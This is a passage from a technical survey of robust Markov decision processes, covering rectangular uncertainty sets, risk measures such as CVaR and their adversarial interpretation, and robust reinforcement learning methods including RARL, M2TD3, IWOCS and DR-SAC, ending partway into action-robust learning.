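Lloyd Shapley introduced games of this type, called stochastic games, in 1953. In them, two players' moves jointly determine both the payoff and the next state. The opponent in a stochastic game can change its move on each visit to a state, whereas nature in the robust problem keeps one model throughout. For s-rectangular sets that are convex, meaning that they contain every average of their members, the opponent's extra freedom doesn't lower the value. There is then an equilibrium in which a policy π\* and a transition model P\* are best responses to each other. Von Neumann's minimax theorem doesn't apply directly to the whole problem, because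 the return is not a simple average over the robot's choices when it visits the same state repeatedly. One of Grand-Clément's proofs instead applies a minimax theorem to the one-step problem in each state.

Training an ordinary agent in a simulator that runs P\* may not produce the equilibrium policy π\*, because other policies may also be optimal there. At the junction, the worst model makes both streets succeed 60% of the time, so street A does as well as the coin toss in that simulator. If the agent settles on A, its guarantee is 5 instead of 6.

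### When the robot can find nature out

Convexity matters because an agent with memory can learn which model it is in. In an example from Grand-Clément's notes, an agent repeatedly leaves its starting point by one of two routes. One always leads to a place worth 1 and the other to a place worth 0, but the agent isn't told which is which. With γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory tosses a coin every time and guarantees 2.37. A policy with memory can toss a coin once, see where it ends up and take the good route from then on, which guarantees 4.29. The set of models is s-rectangular, since all the uncertainty is at the starting point, but the robust Bellman equation gives 2.37 rather than 4.29.

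Suppose instead that the good place can lie behind the first route with any probability p between 0 and 1, and behind the second with probability 1 − p. Nature can then choose p = ½, which leaves the agent with nothing useful to learn, and the best guarantee is 2.37 with or without memory. The set is now convex, and the equation is correct again.

Wang and colleagues checked 36 such combinations. They varied what each side may use (the whole history, the current state and the time, or the current state alone), the type of rectangularity, whether nature's set is convex, and whether the agent may randomise. The equation fails in five combinations, and in all five the agent can use more information about the history or the time than nature can. They attribute these failures to the agent's ability to learn about its opponent. For an agent with memory facing an unchanging nature, they propose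 a policy that explores and then uses what it has found, and prove that it approaches the optimum as γ approaches 1.

### Without rectangularity

If the set isn't rectangular, even finding the worst case of a fixed policy can be NP-hard. A fast general method for finding it could also be used to quickly solve many problems, such as scheduling and route planning, for which nobody has found a fast method.

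Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors to show that computing the worst case can be NP-hard even when the robot makes no choices. The robot moves around a map of n places and earns 1 whenever it is at its starting point. Nature chooses the transition probabilities along the map's roads to keep the robot away from the start for as long as possible. The probabilities of moving into each place must add up to 1, as must the probabilities of moving out. This ties the states together, because raising the probability of moving into a place from one state means lowering it from another. It also means that the average time to get back to the start can't exceed n steps. Nature can hold the total discounted reward down to 1/(1 − γⁿ) exactly when the map has a circular tour that visits every place once. Computing the worst case would therefore reveal whether such a tour exists, which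 is a well-known NP-hard problem.

Grand-Clément presents theorems that leave little room for a condition weaker than rectangularity that would keep the Bellman equation correct. If the equation is to give the right value for every reward function, discount factor and probability distribution over starting points, the set's convex hull must be s-rectangular. For a set that is already convex, s-rectangularity is also necessary if every choice of rewards and discount factor is to have a single policy that is best for all those distributions. The distributions matter because, for any set, there is a policy with memory that is best from each known starting point.

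Grand-Clément notes that several non-rectangular sets remain manageable when the reward depends only on the current state and action, not on where the robot ends up. Researchers have also built sets that are useful for applications with particular structures. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, mention k-rectangular sets, which allow some coupling between states, and factor models, in which a few underlying quantities drive all the transition probabilities. But a designer who wants a method that works for every reward function is left with rectangular sets.

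### What the assumption costs

A program that runs the Bellman equation on a non-rectangular set solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. It does this without reporting an error, even though the difference can be large.

Suppose the robot can make a return trip along a river in a steady wind. It earns 10 for arriving on time on the outward leg, with probability 1 − p, and another 10 for arriving on time on the way back, with probability p. The wind fixes p somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8, and nobody knows where. Whatever p is, the expected total is

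10(1 − p) + 10p = 10.

The alternative is an indoor job that pays a sure 6. The trip is worth 10 in every possible world, so it is the better choice under maximin, minimax regret and expected utility with any prior.

The Bellman equation works backwards, here without discounting. The return leg is worth 10p, which is 2 at worst, when p = 0.2. The outward leg adds 10(1 − p), which is also 2 at worst, but when p = 0.8. The total is 4, so the robot takes the indoor job. This total assumes a headwind in both directions, which no steady wind can produce. On a day with ten such trips, the guarantee would be 100 and the rectangular figure 40, so the shortfall grows with the length of the task.

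The figure of 4 is still a valid lower bound, because a larger set can only lower the minimum. If the makers build their set from data so that it contains the true model with 95% probability, the return they compute from the enlarged set is a valid lower bound with at least that probability. The mistake is to compare the two options by this bound, which is very loose for the trip and exact for the indoor job. But if the wind can turn between the two legs, 4 is the correct worst case and the robot is right to stay indoors. The designer therefore has to judge how fast the environment can change, as well as how large the set should be.

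### Keeping to a plan

Rectangularity also has a justification unrelated to computing. The bettor at Ellsberg's urn made a plan and then wanted to abandon it after hearing news, and the same can happen to the robot. Suppose that at the turning point it can hand the return leg to another robot for a guaranteed 3.

| Plan | Guarantee with one steady wind | Guarantee if the wind may differ on each leg |
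|---|---|---|
| Make the whole trip | 10 | 4 |
| Go out, then take the 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Take the indoor job | 6 | 6 |

With one steady wind, the best plan is to make the whole trip. But at the turning point, every p between 0.2 and 0.8 is still possible, however the outward leg went. The return leg alone guarantees 2, which is less than the 3 for giving it up, so a robot that recalculates its worst case there gives it up. The robot has then followed the middle plan, which guarantees 5, less than the 6 guaranteed by a plan it rejected that morning.

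Rectangularity removes this conflict, as Epstein and Schneider showed for sets of priors in general. In the last column of the table, the robot takes the indoor job. If it reached the turning point anyway, it would take the 3, which is also what a plan made in the morning would have specified. Garrido-Merchán equates Bellman's principle of optimality with what game theorists call subgame perfection, the requirement that a plan remain optimal in every situation that could arise, including those it was meant to avoid.

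The designer therefore has to choose between two sets. The set that matches the makers' actual beliefs guarantees 10, but only if the robot sticks to a plan that looks wrong halfway through, and finding such a plan is NP-hard in general. Enlarging the set until it is rectangular gives a plan that the robot can compute and will want to follow, but that plan also guards against winds that nobody believes in. A robot that knows it will reconsider gains nothing here from the more accurate set. It can foresee that the trip will end at the turning point with a guarantee of 5, so it too should take the indoor job.

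For a person, the inability to stick to a plan is a serious matter. It seems less serious for a machine, since engineers can fix the policy before the robot leaves and never let it reconsider. That weakens the argument from consistency, but the argument from computation is as strong as before. Most learning methods also work out the value of each state from that state onwards, so they in effect reconsider at every step even when the finished policy never does. (Nested risk measures, which score risk stage by stage, work backwards in the same way.)

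### How large a problem can be solved

An sa-rectangular set adds a fairly small search to each step of value iteration, because the program can treat each action separately. With an s-rectangular set, the program must solve a small game in every state on every pass. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem used commercial optimisation software to solve these games, which Ho and colleagues consider suitable mainly for small problems.

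The method that Ho and colleagues published in 2026 applies when nature has a budget in each state for moving the probabilities away from their nominal values, as with the two streets. Suppose the candidate value at that junction is 6. Nature can hold the robot to 6 only if the budget is large enough to lower every action's value to 6, since otherwise the robot would choose an action that is still worth more. Lowering street A from 8 to 6 takes a change of 0.2 and lowering street B from 7 to 6 takes 0.1. The total equals the budget of 0.3, so 6 is the value. In general, the program finds the smallest change that lowers each action to the candidate value, adds up these changes, and adjusts the candidate until the total matches the budget. It can find the smallest change for each action separately, and each of these problems is much simpler than the game.

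Ho and colleagues report that their method is several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers for several common ways of measuring the distance between probabilities. It is often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary Markov decision process, so doubling the problem's size increases the relative slowdown only slightly. They contrast it with a 2021 method by Derman and colleagues that is almost as fast as the ordinary calculation but allows nature's probabilities to be negative or not add up to 1, which can make the policy too cautious. That method also needs the uncertainty set to shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of states.

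Linear programming, another standard way of solving ordinary Markov decision processes, works less well for robust ones. Grand-Clément gives a linear program for sa-rectangular sets, but it needs a separate group of variables for every policy that doesn't randomise, which means more than a million groups with two actions and twenty states. A recent convex formulation also covers s-rectangular sets, but Ho and colleagues point out that it relies on exponentially large coefficients, so it isn't yet practical.

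All of these methods store a value for every state, which is impossible if the state includes continuous quantities such as a drone's position and velocity. The usual remedy is to approximate V with a formula with a limited number of parameters, but in the robust problem the repeated substitution can then diverge. One earlier guarantee of convergence required that no model in the set make any transition more than 1/γ times as likely as the nominal model does. At γ = 0.99, that lets a transition's probability exceed its nominal value by only about 1% of that value.

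*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this restriction by giving the set a simpler structure. The designer supplies a finite list of transition models, and nature chooses a weighted mixture of them in each state. The method needs only samples from the listed models, and its memory use doesn't depend on the size of the state space. The number of samples grows roughly as 1/ε² for an error of ε, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples, and no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. When the method approximates V, the guarantee holds only up to the approximation error.

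One example is a supply chain in which the listed models stand for low, normal and peak customer demand. Because the set is s-rectangular, the worst case can use a different model at each stock level. It can have peak demand whenever the shelves are empty and low demand whenever they are full, even if the real uncertainty is about a single demand rate that stays the same throughout.

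## Is preparing for an adversary the same as being averse to risk?

In the robust problems so far, the designer did not trust the odds. A designer who trusts the odds completely can still care more about bad outcomes than good ones. According to *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023), most people prefer a sure 50 to a 5% chance of 1,000, although both average 50. This preference is risk aversion, and it involves no opponent. Even so, a risk-averse agent often makes the same choices as one that prepares for an adversary.

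### Scoring a distribution of returns

A risk measure turns the distribution of a return X into one number and gives bad outcomes extra weight. Suppose that each day the robot earns 10 with probability 0.9, earns nothing with probability 0.08, and crashes and loses 100 with probability 0.02. Its average return is 7 per day.

Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the largest number z for which the chance of earning less than z is at most α. At α = 0.05, the robot's VaR is 0, because it earns less than 0 on 2% of days but less than 10 on 10% of them.

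Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean outcome over the worst fraction α of cases. The worst 5% of days are made up of the 2% with a crash and another 3% with no earnings, so CVaR is −40. An equivalent formula is

CVaR_α(X) = max over z of [ z − (1/α) · E[ max(z − X, 0) ] ].

The entropic risk measure is

−θ · log E[ exp(−X/θ) ]

where a smaller θ means more caution. At θ = 50 it is 1.8 for this robot. For large θ it is close to the mean minus the variance divided by 2θ.

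If the penalty for a crash were 1,000 instead of 100, CVaR would fall to −400 and the entropic measure to −804. VaR would still be 0, because it depends on how often bad outcomes occur and not on how bad they are.

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. Grand-Clément states them for returns:

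- If X never returns less than Y, the score of X is at least the score of Y.
- Adding a sure amount c to every return adds c to the score.
- Splitting a job between X and Y scores at least as well as the same split of their scores, so ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≥ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y) for any share λ between 0 and 1.
- Multiplying every return by a positive number multiplies the score by that number.

CVaR has all four properties. VaR lacks the third, and the entropic measure lacks the fourth.

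### The adversary inside a risk measure

When there are finitely many outcomes, every coherent risk measure can be written as

ρ(X) = min over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[X]

where 𝒬 is a set of probability distributions over the outcomes, called the risk envelope, and E_Q is the average under Q. This is the dual representation. It is the same formula that Gilboa and Schmeidler gave for an agent with a set of priors. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, point out how closely the theory of risk measures is connected to the theory of preferences under uncertainty.

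For CVaR, the envelope contains every distribution that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than 1/α. Nature lowers the average most by moving as much probability as it can onto the worst outcomes. In the crash example, the limit is a factor of 20, so nature raises the chance of a crash from 0.02 to 0.4 and puts the other 0.6 on days with no earnings. The average is then −40, which is also the mean of the worst 5% of days under the original distribution.

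The choice between Bold, Hedge and Safe shows the effect on decisions. Suppose dry and icy roads are equally likely in the nominal model. Nature can then raise the probability of ice to 0.5/α, capped at 1.

| α | Highest probability of ice | Bold | Hedge | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 5/6 | 0.6 | 8 | 8.2 | 8 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

As α falls, the choice switches from Bold to Hedge at α = 6/7 and from Hedge to Safe at α = 4/5. At α = 1/2 and below, CVaR is the same rule as maximin.

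The dual form of the entropic measure is Hansen and Sargent's multiplier score. Nature can choose any probabilities, and it chooses those that minimize the expected return plus θ times the relative entropy, their measure of distance from the nominal odds. To do this, it multiplies each outcome's nominal probability by exp(−X/θ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. At θ = 10, this raises the probability of ice to 0.88 against Bold and 0.69 against Hedge, but leaves it at 0.5 against Safe, whose return is the same with or without ice. The scores are 5.7, 8.2 and 8, so the robot chooses Hedge. If every return doubled, it would choose Safe, because the same change in probabilities would lower the expected return by twice as much while the entropy term stayed the same. The measure therefore lacks the fourth property. Replacing the entropy term with a hard limit of −log α on the relative entropy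 gives a coherent measure called the entropic value at risk.

Nobody could tell from these choices whether the robot's owner dislikes icy days or distrusts the weather forecast. But an owner who set α = 5/6 out of distrust should move it towards 1 as the data confirm the even odds, and would end up choosing Bold. An owner who set it out of dislike for icy days has no such reason to change it.

A risk measure also needs nominal odds to start from. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) distinguishes robust methods, which need only a list of plausible worlds, from risk-sensitive methods, which also take account of how likely the outcomes are. If ice has a nominal probability of 1%, CVaR at α = 1/2 raises that to at most 2%, and Bold is still clearly the better choice. Hedge becomes better only when α falls below about 0.017. This reliance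 on nominal odds is an advantage for anyone who shares Harsanyi's complaint that maximin gives remote possibilities too much influence, but a weakness if the 1% was a guess.

### The risk of the whole trip and the risk of each leg

When the robot makes a sequence of decisions, it can apply a risk measure once, to the total return, or again at each step, to the value of what comes next. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002), in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement*, explain that risk over several periods raises new questions, partly because information arrives along the way.

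In this version of the return trip along the river, the odds are known. The robot arrives on time with probability 1/2 on each leg, independently, and earns 10 each time it does. Its total is 20 on a quarter of days, 10 on half, and 0 on the rest. The indoor job still earns it a guaranteed 6.

| α | CVaR of the total | CVaR applied afresh on each leg |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
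| 5/8 | 6 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 0 |

At α = 1/2, the worst half of days is split equally between days that bring 0 and days that bring 10, so they average 5. Applying the measure separately to each leg counts only the late half of that leg, which gives 0. At α = 0.7, the two versions lead to different decisions because the trip beats the indoor job in one column and loses to it in the other.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) showed that the CVaR of the total corresponds to an adversary that multiplies the transition probabilities at each step by factors of its choice, whose product along any path can't exceed 1/α. In general, the factors must be allowed to depend on the path so far. At α = 1/2 the limit is 2. The adversary can use all of it to make the outward leg certain to be late, but then the return leg keeps its even odds and the expected total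 is 5. Because the limit applies to the whole trip, the adversary can't bring about the worst outcome at every step.

When CVaR is applied separately to each leg, nature gets a new factor of 2 on each one and can make both late. Chow and colleagues credit Takayuki Osogami with the general result that applying a coherent risk measure step by step is equivalent to a robust Markov decision process with a rectangular uncertainty set. In the table's example, where α = 5/8, nature can raise the chance of being late from 0.5 to 0.8 on each leg. The score is 4, the same score that the robust Bellman equation gave for a wind that could turn between the legs.

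The gap between the two versions grows with the length of the task. Over a hundred such legs at α = 1/2, the CVaR of the total is about 460 out of an average of 500, because good and bad legs mostly cancel out. If CVaR is applied anew on each leg, the result is still 0. An owner who applies the measure at every step to avoid a bad year could therefore get a far more cautious robot than intended.

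An adversary's budget can also be a count. In what Grand-Clément calls the "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice" model, nature may depart from the nominal transition model at most k times along a path. If nature may make one leg in a hundred certain to be late, the robot expects 495. Dynamic programming can solve this problem if a count of past departures is added to the state. But the robot has to know the count, and it can't tell from a late arrival whether nature interfered or it was unlucky.

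Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, extend the step-by-step equivalence to risk measures that lack the fourth property. In their soft robust problem, nature may choose any transition probabilities at every step, and the return includes a penalty that depends on how far these are from the nominal ones. In their risk-sensitive problem, the agent knows the nominal probabilities and applies a risk measure to the value of the next state. If the penalty is the one in the risk measure's dual form, every policy has the same value in both problems, so the optimal policies are also the same. A relative entropy penalty corresponds to the entropic risk measure. A penalty that is zero inside a set of transition probabilities and infinite outside it gives the ordinary robust problem.

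The robot in the three-cell corridor is an example. Its simulator set the success rate of driving to 0.7, and its uncertainty set allowed the rate to fall to 0.5. CVaR at α = 0.6 weights failure as if its probability were 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 instead of 0.3. A robot that takes the simulator's rate as correct and applies this measure whenever it drives would therefore choose the same actions as the robust one.

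For randomised policies, Zhang and colleagues average over the agent's random choice of action and apply the risk measure only to what the environment does next. An older definition, the Markov risk measure, also treats the agent's randomness as a risk, so the corresponding uncertainty set changes with the policy, whereas in an ordinary robust problem it is fixed. The two definitions agree for policies that don't randomise.

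### A decomposition that overstates the result

CVaR applied at every step has a Bellman equation and produces plans that the robot has no reason to abandon partway through. The CVaR of the total return can lead to the same change of plan as the steady wind did at the turning point. It is also harder to optimise, because the best action may depend on how much reward the robot has already collected.

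Chow and colleagues proposed keeping track of a risk level instead. They started from a decomposition by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler, which is correct for any fixed policy:

CVaR_α(X) = min over ζ of Σ ζ(s) · CVaR_β(s)(X | s), with β(s) = α · ζ(s)/p(s).

Here p(s) is the nominal probability that the next state is s, and ζ(s) is the probability that nature gives it, which can be at most p(s)/α. If nature makes a state more likely, it uses some of its budget, so the risk level β(s) is closer to 1. To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues let the robot choose the best action for each state and risk level, inside nature's minimisation.

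*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that this last step can fail. In its counterexample, α is 1/2 and the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In one state it receives 10. In the other it can either take 0 or accept a gamble that returns 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. A policy that takes the 0 has a CVaR of 0. A policy that gambles has a CVaR of −14, because its worst half consists of the 20% of cases that return −50 and another 30% that return 10. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the proposed equation gives 4.

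The equation gives the wrong score because it lets the agent choose its action after seeing nature's weights. Against a fixed policy of taking the 0, nature would put all the probability on the state with the choice. In the equation, the agent would respond to that by switching to the gamble, which is worth 40 on average. Nature's best weight for that state is therefore 0.6, where the risk level is also 0.6 and both actions are worth 0. The other state contributes 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is the whole score. Because the actions tie, a program could return the gamble and report a score of 4 when the actual score is −14. In matching pennies, tossing a coin removed the difference between moving first and moving second. Randomizing doesn't help here, because under CVaR a random mixture of policies never scores above the better of them.

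Hau and colleagues found that a finer grid of risk levels doesn't remove the error. Their result refutes the optimality claims of several papers that used the method, which had also been applied to motion planning for automated vehicles. They suspect that nobody noticed the error because the decomposition does work for evaluating a fixed policy. The equivalence between CVaR and a budgeted adversary still holds, because it also concerns a fixed policy. For the entropic value at risk, an earlier decomposition is wrong even for a fixed policy.

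Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, examined this failure further and showed that when a policy's actions depend on the tracked risk level, the equation can overestimate the policy's true CVaR but never underestimate it. They also constructed a problem in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting level. This weakens one of the method's attractions, that a single run seemed to give the best policies for all levels. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest.

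A correct method uses the formula for CVaR that contains z. The program fixes z, adds the reward earned so far to the state, and finds the policy with the smallest expected shortfall below z. It then repeats this for other values of z and keeps the best result. The program maximises over policies and the formula maximises over z, so the order of the two steps makes no difference. In the counterexample, this method gives the correct value, 0. However, the problem is larger, because accumulated reward is continuous and has no natural upper limit, whereas a risk level always lies between 0 and 1.

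### Where the equivalence ends

Value at risk (VaR) has no risk envelope, because it lacks the third property of coherence, which every worst-case average has. Suppose a load worth 100 can go in one van or be split evenly between two, and each van has an independent 4% chance of a crash that destroys whatever it carries. At α = 0.05, VaR is 0 for one van but −50 for the split, because the chance of at least one crash rises to 7.8%. CVaR is higher for the split, at −51.6 against −80. In the table of driving policies, maximising VaR selects Safe for α below 1/2 and Bold from there upwards, so it never selects Hedge.

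Penalising variance can lead to stranger choices. If the score is the mean minus 0.2 times the variance, Bold gets 10 − 20 = −10, which is worse than staying in the garage for a sure 0. But Bold never earns less than 0, so no adversary that only changes the odds could make it worse than staying in the garage. The corresponding entropic measure, with θ = 2.5, gives Bold 1.7, which is still better than the garage. The two scores are close only when the spread of returns is small compared with θ.

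A robust agent may also accept a lot of risk. Under a single steady wind, a maximin robot takes the river trip because its expected total is always 10. Yet if the odds are even and the legs independent, the robot comes home with nothing on a quarter of days. Rigter describes robust Markov decision processes as averse to uncertainty about the model but neutral to chance variation within each model, which he considers natural when the policy will run many times. No choice of α makes CVaR match maximin over the steady-wind set. CVaR scores the trip at 10 only when α = 1, but it then scores a single leg at 5, whereas maximin scores that leg at 2.

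CVaR and the entropic measure can only reweight outcomes that the nominal model already contains. If the simulator has no ice, the probability of ice stays zero whatever factor nature multiplies it by, so no value of α or θ prepares the robot for it. A designer can, however, include ice when specifying an uncertainty set.

Minimax regret doesn't fit either, because a policy's regret depends on what other policies were available. Suppose the makers add a mirror image of Hedge that returns 5 on dry roads and 13 on ice. With even odds, it has the same distribution of returns as Hedge, so CVaR and the entropic measure score the two equally. But Hedge's largest regret is 8, while its mirror image's is 15. An owner could apply CVaR to the regret instead of the return, which is equivalent to minimax regret when α is small enough.

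## How do current methods train a robust agent, and which rule does each one follow?

A robot with cameras and a dozen motors has too many states for a table of values, so engineers train neural networks instead. Most of the methods below use two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which takes in a state and outputs an action. The critic, written Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The program repeatedly runs the policy in a simulator, moves Q(s, a) towards the observed reward plus γ times the critic's estimate for the next step, and adjusts the actor towards actions with a higher Q. Each adjustment is a small step along a gradient, the direction in which the score improves fastest.

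Training an agent in a single simulator is meant to maximize its expected return under the nominal model. Robust methods add a disturbance, and Moos and colleagues group these methods by where it enters: the transition probabilities, outside forces, the agent's actions or its observations. The decision rule a method follows depends mostly on how the program picks the disturbance.

### Drawing the world at random

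Let ω stand for the simulator's uncertain settings, such as the robot's mass and the friction of the road, and Ω for their possible values. J(π, ω) is the expected return of policy π under those settings. Domain randomisation, which dates from 2017, maximises

average over ω drawn from Ω of J(π, ω).

The program draws a new ω before each episode without revealing it to the agent, and otherwise runs the ordinary loop. The rule is expected utility, with the designer's sampling distribution as the prior. It is not maximin, as the example of the robot that took the shortcut showed. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) makes the same point, but adds that the method has worked convincingly in applications. The method is still a standard baseline, for example in *Taming the Adversary* (2026).

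When ω is drawn uniformly, how often the agent sees each kind of world depends on how the designer describes the world, so the choice is not neutral. If friction is uniform between 0.1 and 1, the road is very slippery (below 0.2) in 11% of episodes. Braking distance is proportional to one over friction. If the designer instead makes braking distance uniform over the same range of roads, the road is very slippery in 56% of episodes. Assigning equal probabilities had the same problem when "icy" was split into black ice and packed snow.

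### A second learner that pushes the robot

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced RARL, which replaces the random draw with an opponent. The method starts from an idea in H∞-control that an error in a model can be treated as an extra force. Suppose a cart weighs 12 kg instead of the simulator's 10 kg, and its motor pushes with 24 newtons. It accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, just as a 10 kg cart with the same motor force would if something pushed back with 4 newtons. An agent that can cope with every such push should also cope with the wrong mass.

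The objective is

max over π of min over ν of the expected return when π drives and ν pushes

where ν is the adversary's policy. Both see the state and act at the same moment, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. Training alternates. The program holds the adversary fixed and improves the agent for a number of rounds, then holds the agent fixed and improves the adversary, and so on. Pinto and colleagues tested this on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that most work in this area uses. The adversary could push a one-legged hopper on its foot, or a two-legged walker on both feet.

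Pinto and colleagues present RARL as a way of optimising CVaR, with the limit on the adversary's force in place of α. The comparison is loose because the adversary has no budget for the episode as a whole, so it can push as hard as the limit allows at every step, however improbable that would be. The rule is closer to maximin over all sequences of forces within the limit, as in the example of the river wind that could turn between legs of the trip.

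RARL makes two approximations. It represents model errors as a handful of forces applied at chosen points, which leaves out, for example, a fault in the camera. It also uses a trained network to approximate the inner minimum. If that network has not learned the most damaging push, the return during training is higher than the true worst case.

The original loop of alternating updates is still in use. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies it to small unmanned aircraft, using the common algorithm PPO for the updates. But the alternating updates can fail to converge, and much recent work changes the adversary's task to make training steadier. Some of this work controls the adversary's strength during training, including *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023).

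Two of the newest versions also change the rule. One is RACER, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*. They found that an unrestrained adversary keeps knocking the robot over, and that a robot lying on the ground learns little. RACER gives the adversary the reward −(r + R(s)), where r is the agent's reward and R(s) grows as the robot gets closer to falling. The adversary therefore eases off when the robot is already in trouble. This may well train the agent better, but the adversary is no longer trained to minimize the agent's return, so its failure to find a damaging push is weaker evidence about the worst case.

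*Taming the Adversary* instead scores the contest by dividing the agent's accumulated cost by the accumulated squared size of the disturbance, so a huge push that does moderate damage no longer helps the adversary. If the agent could hold this ratio to at most c against every disturbance, its accumulated cost would be at most c times the accumulated squared size of the disturbance. This bound, called the H∞ guarantee, needs no fixed force limit, but it loosens as the disturbances grow.

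### Settings that stay the same for a whole episode

A robot's mass doesn't change from one step to the next to spite it. M2TD3, from Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, is designed for settings that are unknown but fixed during an episode. Its objective is

max over π of min over ω in Ω of J(π, ω).

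The critic takes the settings as a third input, Q(s, a, ω), so the program can ask how the same action would turn out with a heavier robot. The loop runs as follows:

1. Draw an ω, run an episode with it, and store each step along with the ω that applied.
2. Adjust the critic on a random sample of stored steps.
3. Move the actor a small step towards higher Q and, at the same time, move the current guess at the worst ω a small step towards lower Q.

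A single guess can get stuck. If a balancing robot fails both when its pole is very light and when it is very heavy, a guess at the heavy end will never reach the light end, and the agent may learn to cope only with heavy poles. M2TD3 therefore keeps several guesses, five in the main version, and uses whichever gives the lowest Q. It redraws a guess that comes too close to another or is seldom the worst. It draws the settings for its episodes uniformly from Ω at first, and later mostly from near the guesses.

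M2TD3 follows the maximin rule, but it approximates the inner minimum using a few guesses at the worst case and a learned critic. If the critic is wrong about light poles, the search for the worst case will be wrong too. M2TD3 is also limited to deterministic policies.

Zouitine and colleagues classify M2TD3 as a method for problems where the adversary may change the model at every step. That seems to misdescribe its target, because the critic's update keeps the same ω for the next step. A related method, M3DDPG, searches for the worst ω again at each step, and Tanabe and colleagues found it too conservative when ω stays fixed.

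### Solving one ordinary problem after another

IWOCS (incremental worst-case search), the method that Zouitine and colleagues propose, never trains the agent and an adversary against each other. It starts with one transition model and trains an ordinary agent for it. It then searches the whole uncertainty set for the model in which the current policy does worst, trains another ordinary agent for that model, and adds it to a list. The policy combines everything on the list:

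choose the a that maximises the lowest Qⱼ(s, a) over the models j found so far

where Qⱼ is the critic of the agent trained for model j. The program stops when the policy's worst return matches the value that the combined critics predicted.

For rectangular sets of models and policies without memory, the highest worst-case return equals the lowest optimal return over all the models, so solving the ordinary problem for the model with the lowest optimal return gives the robust value. In a small grid world where wind could blow the agent back along three corridors, IWOCS found the worst model after two iterations and reached the same value as robust value iteration.

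It isn't guaranteed to do so in general. Each Qⱼ is the value of acting perfectly in model j from then on, but the agent doesn't know which model it is in. Suppose the delivery robot can take a sure 6 or drive to a fork where one branch is worth 10 and the other 0. There are two possible models, which differ only in which branch is the good one. A robot that knew the model would earn 10 by driving to the fork in either case. The lowest Qⱼ for driving there is therefore 10, so the combined policy drives there. At the fork, the lowest Qⱼ is 0 for both branches, and whichever the robot picks is worth 0 in one of the models. Searching again finds a worst model that is already on the list, so nothing changes, and the robot is guaranteed only 0 when it could have taken the sure 6.

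This set isn't sa-rectangular, so the example doesn't contradict the theory. But Zouitine and colleagues note that the MuJoCo tasks they test on aren't rectangular either, because the same mass and friction coefficient apply in every state.

The version for those tasks trains each agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards the policy for randomness. It finds the worst model by evolutionary search, which tries many settings and concentrates on the most damaging. In states where none of the stored critics has enough training data, it falls back on a policy trained by domain randomisation. The intended rule is maximin, but the method applies it to a short list of models instead of the whole uncertainty set, and in unfamiliar states it in effect follows expected utility.

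### The worst case around a batch of data

Sometimes there is no simulator, and the agent must learn from a record of past trips. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces distributionally robust soft actor-critic, which trains on such a record. For every state and action, nature may choose any distribution over next states whose relative entropy from the nominal one is at most δ. If driving succeeds with a nominal probability of 0.7, for example, a δ of 0.087 lets nature lower that probability to 0.5. The agent follows maximin over an sa-rectangular set, but it maximises the worst-case value of the return plus SAC's bonus for randomness, rather than of the return alone.

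Searching over all those distributions would be hopeless with continuous states. The dual form turns it into a search for one number β per state and action:

max over β ≥ 0 of [ −β · log E[ exp(−V(s′)/β) ] − βδ ]

where E is the average under the nominal model. With δ = −log α, this is the entropic value at risk, applied afresh at every step.

DR-SAC replaces the separate searches for β with a network that outputs a β for any state and action, and it adjusts this network by a few gradient steps at each update. It estimates the unknown nominal model with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate next states like those in the data. Any β gives a value at or below the true worst-case value, so a poorly trained β-network makes the agent too cautious. Averaging over a few generated states tends to cause the opposite error, because it often misses the rare bad state and so makes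 the estimated worst-case value too high.

The shared β-network makes DR-SAC practical to train. Cui and colleagues report that RFQI, an earlier robust method for recorded data, took 93 minutes to train to balance a pole on a cart, while DR-SAC took 4 minutes.

### Disturbed actions

Uncertainty about the whole world is hard to specify, so *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) considers only uncertainty about the agent's own actions, which it defines in two ways.

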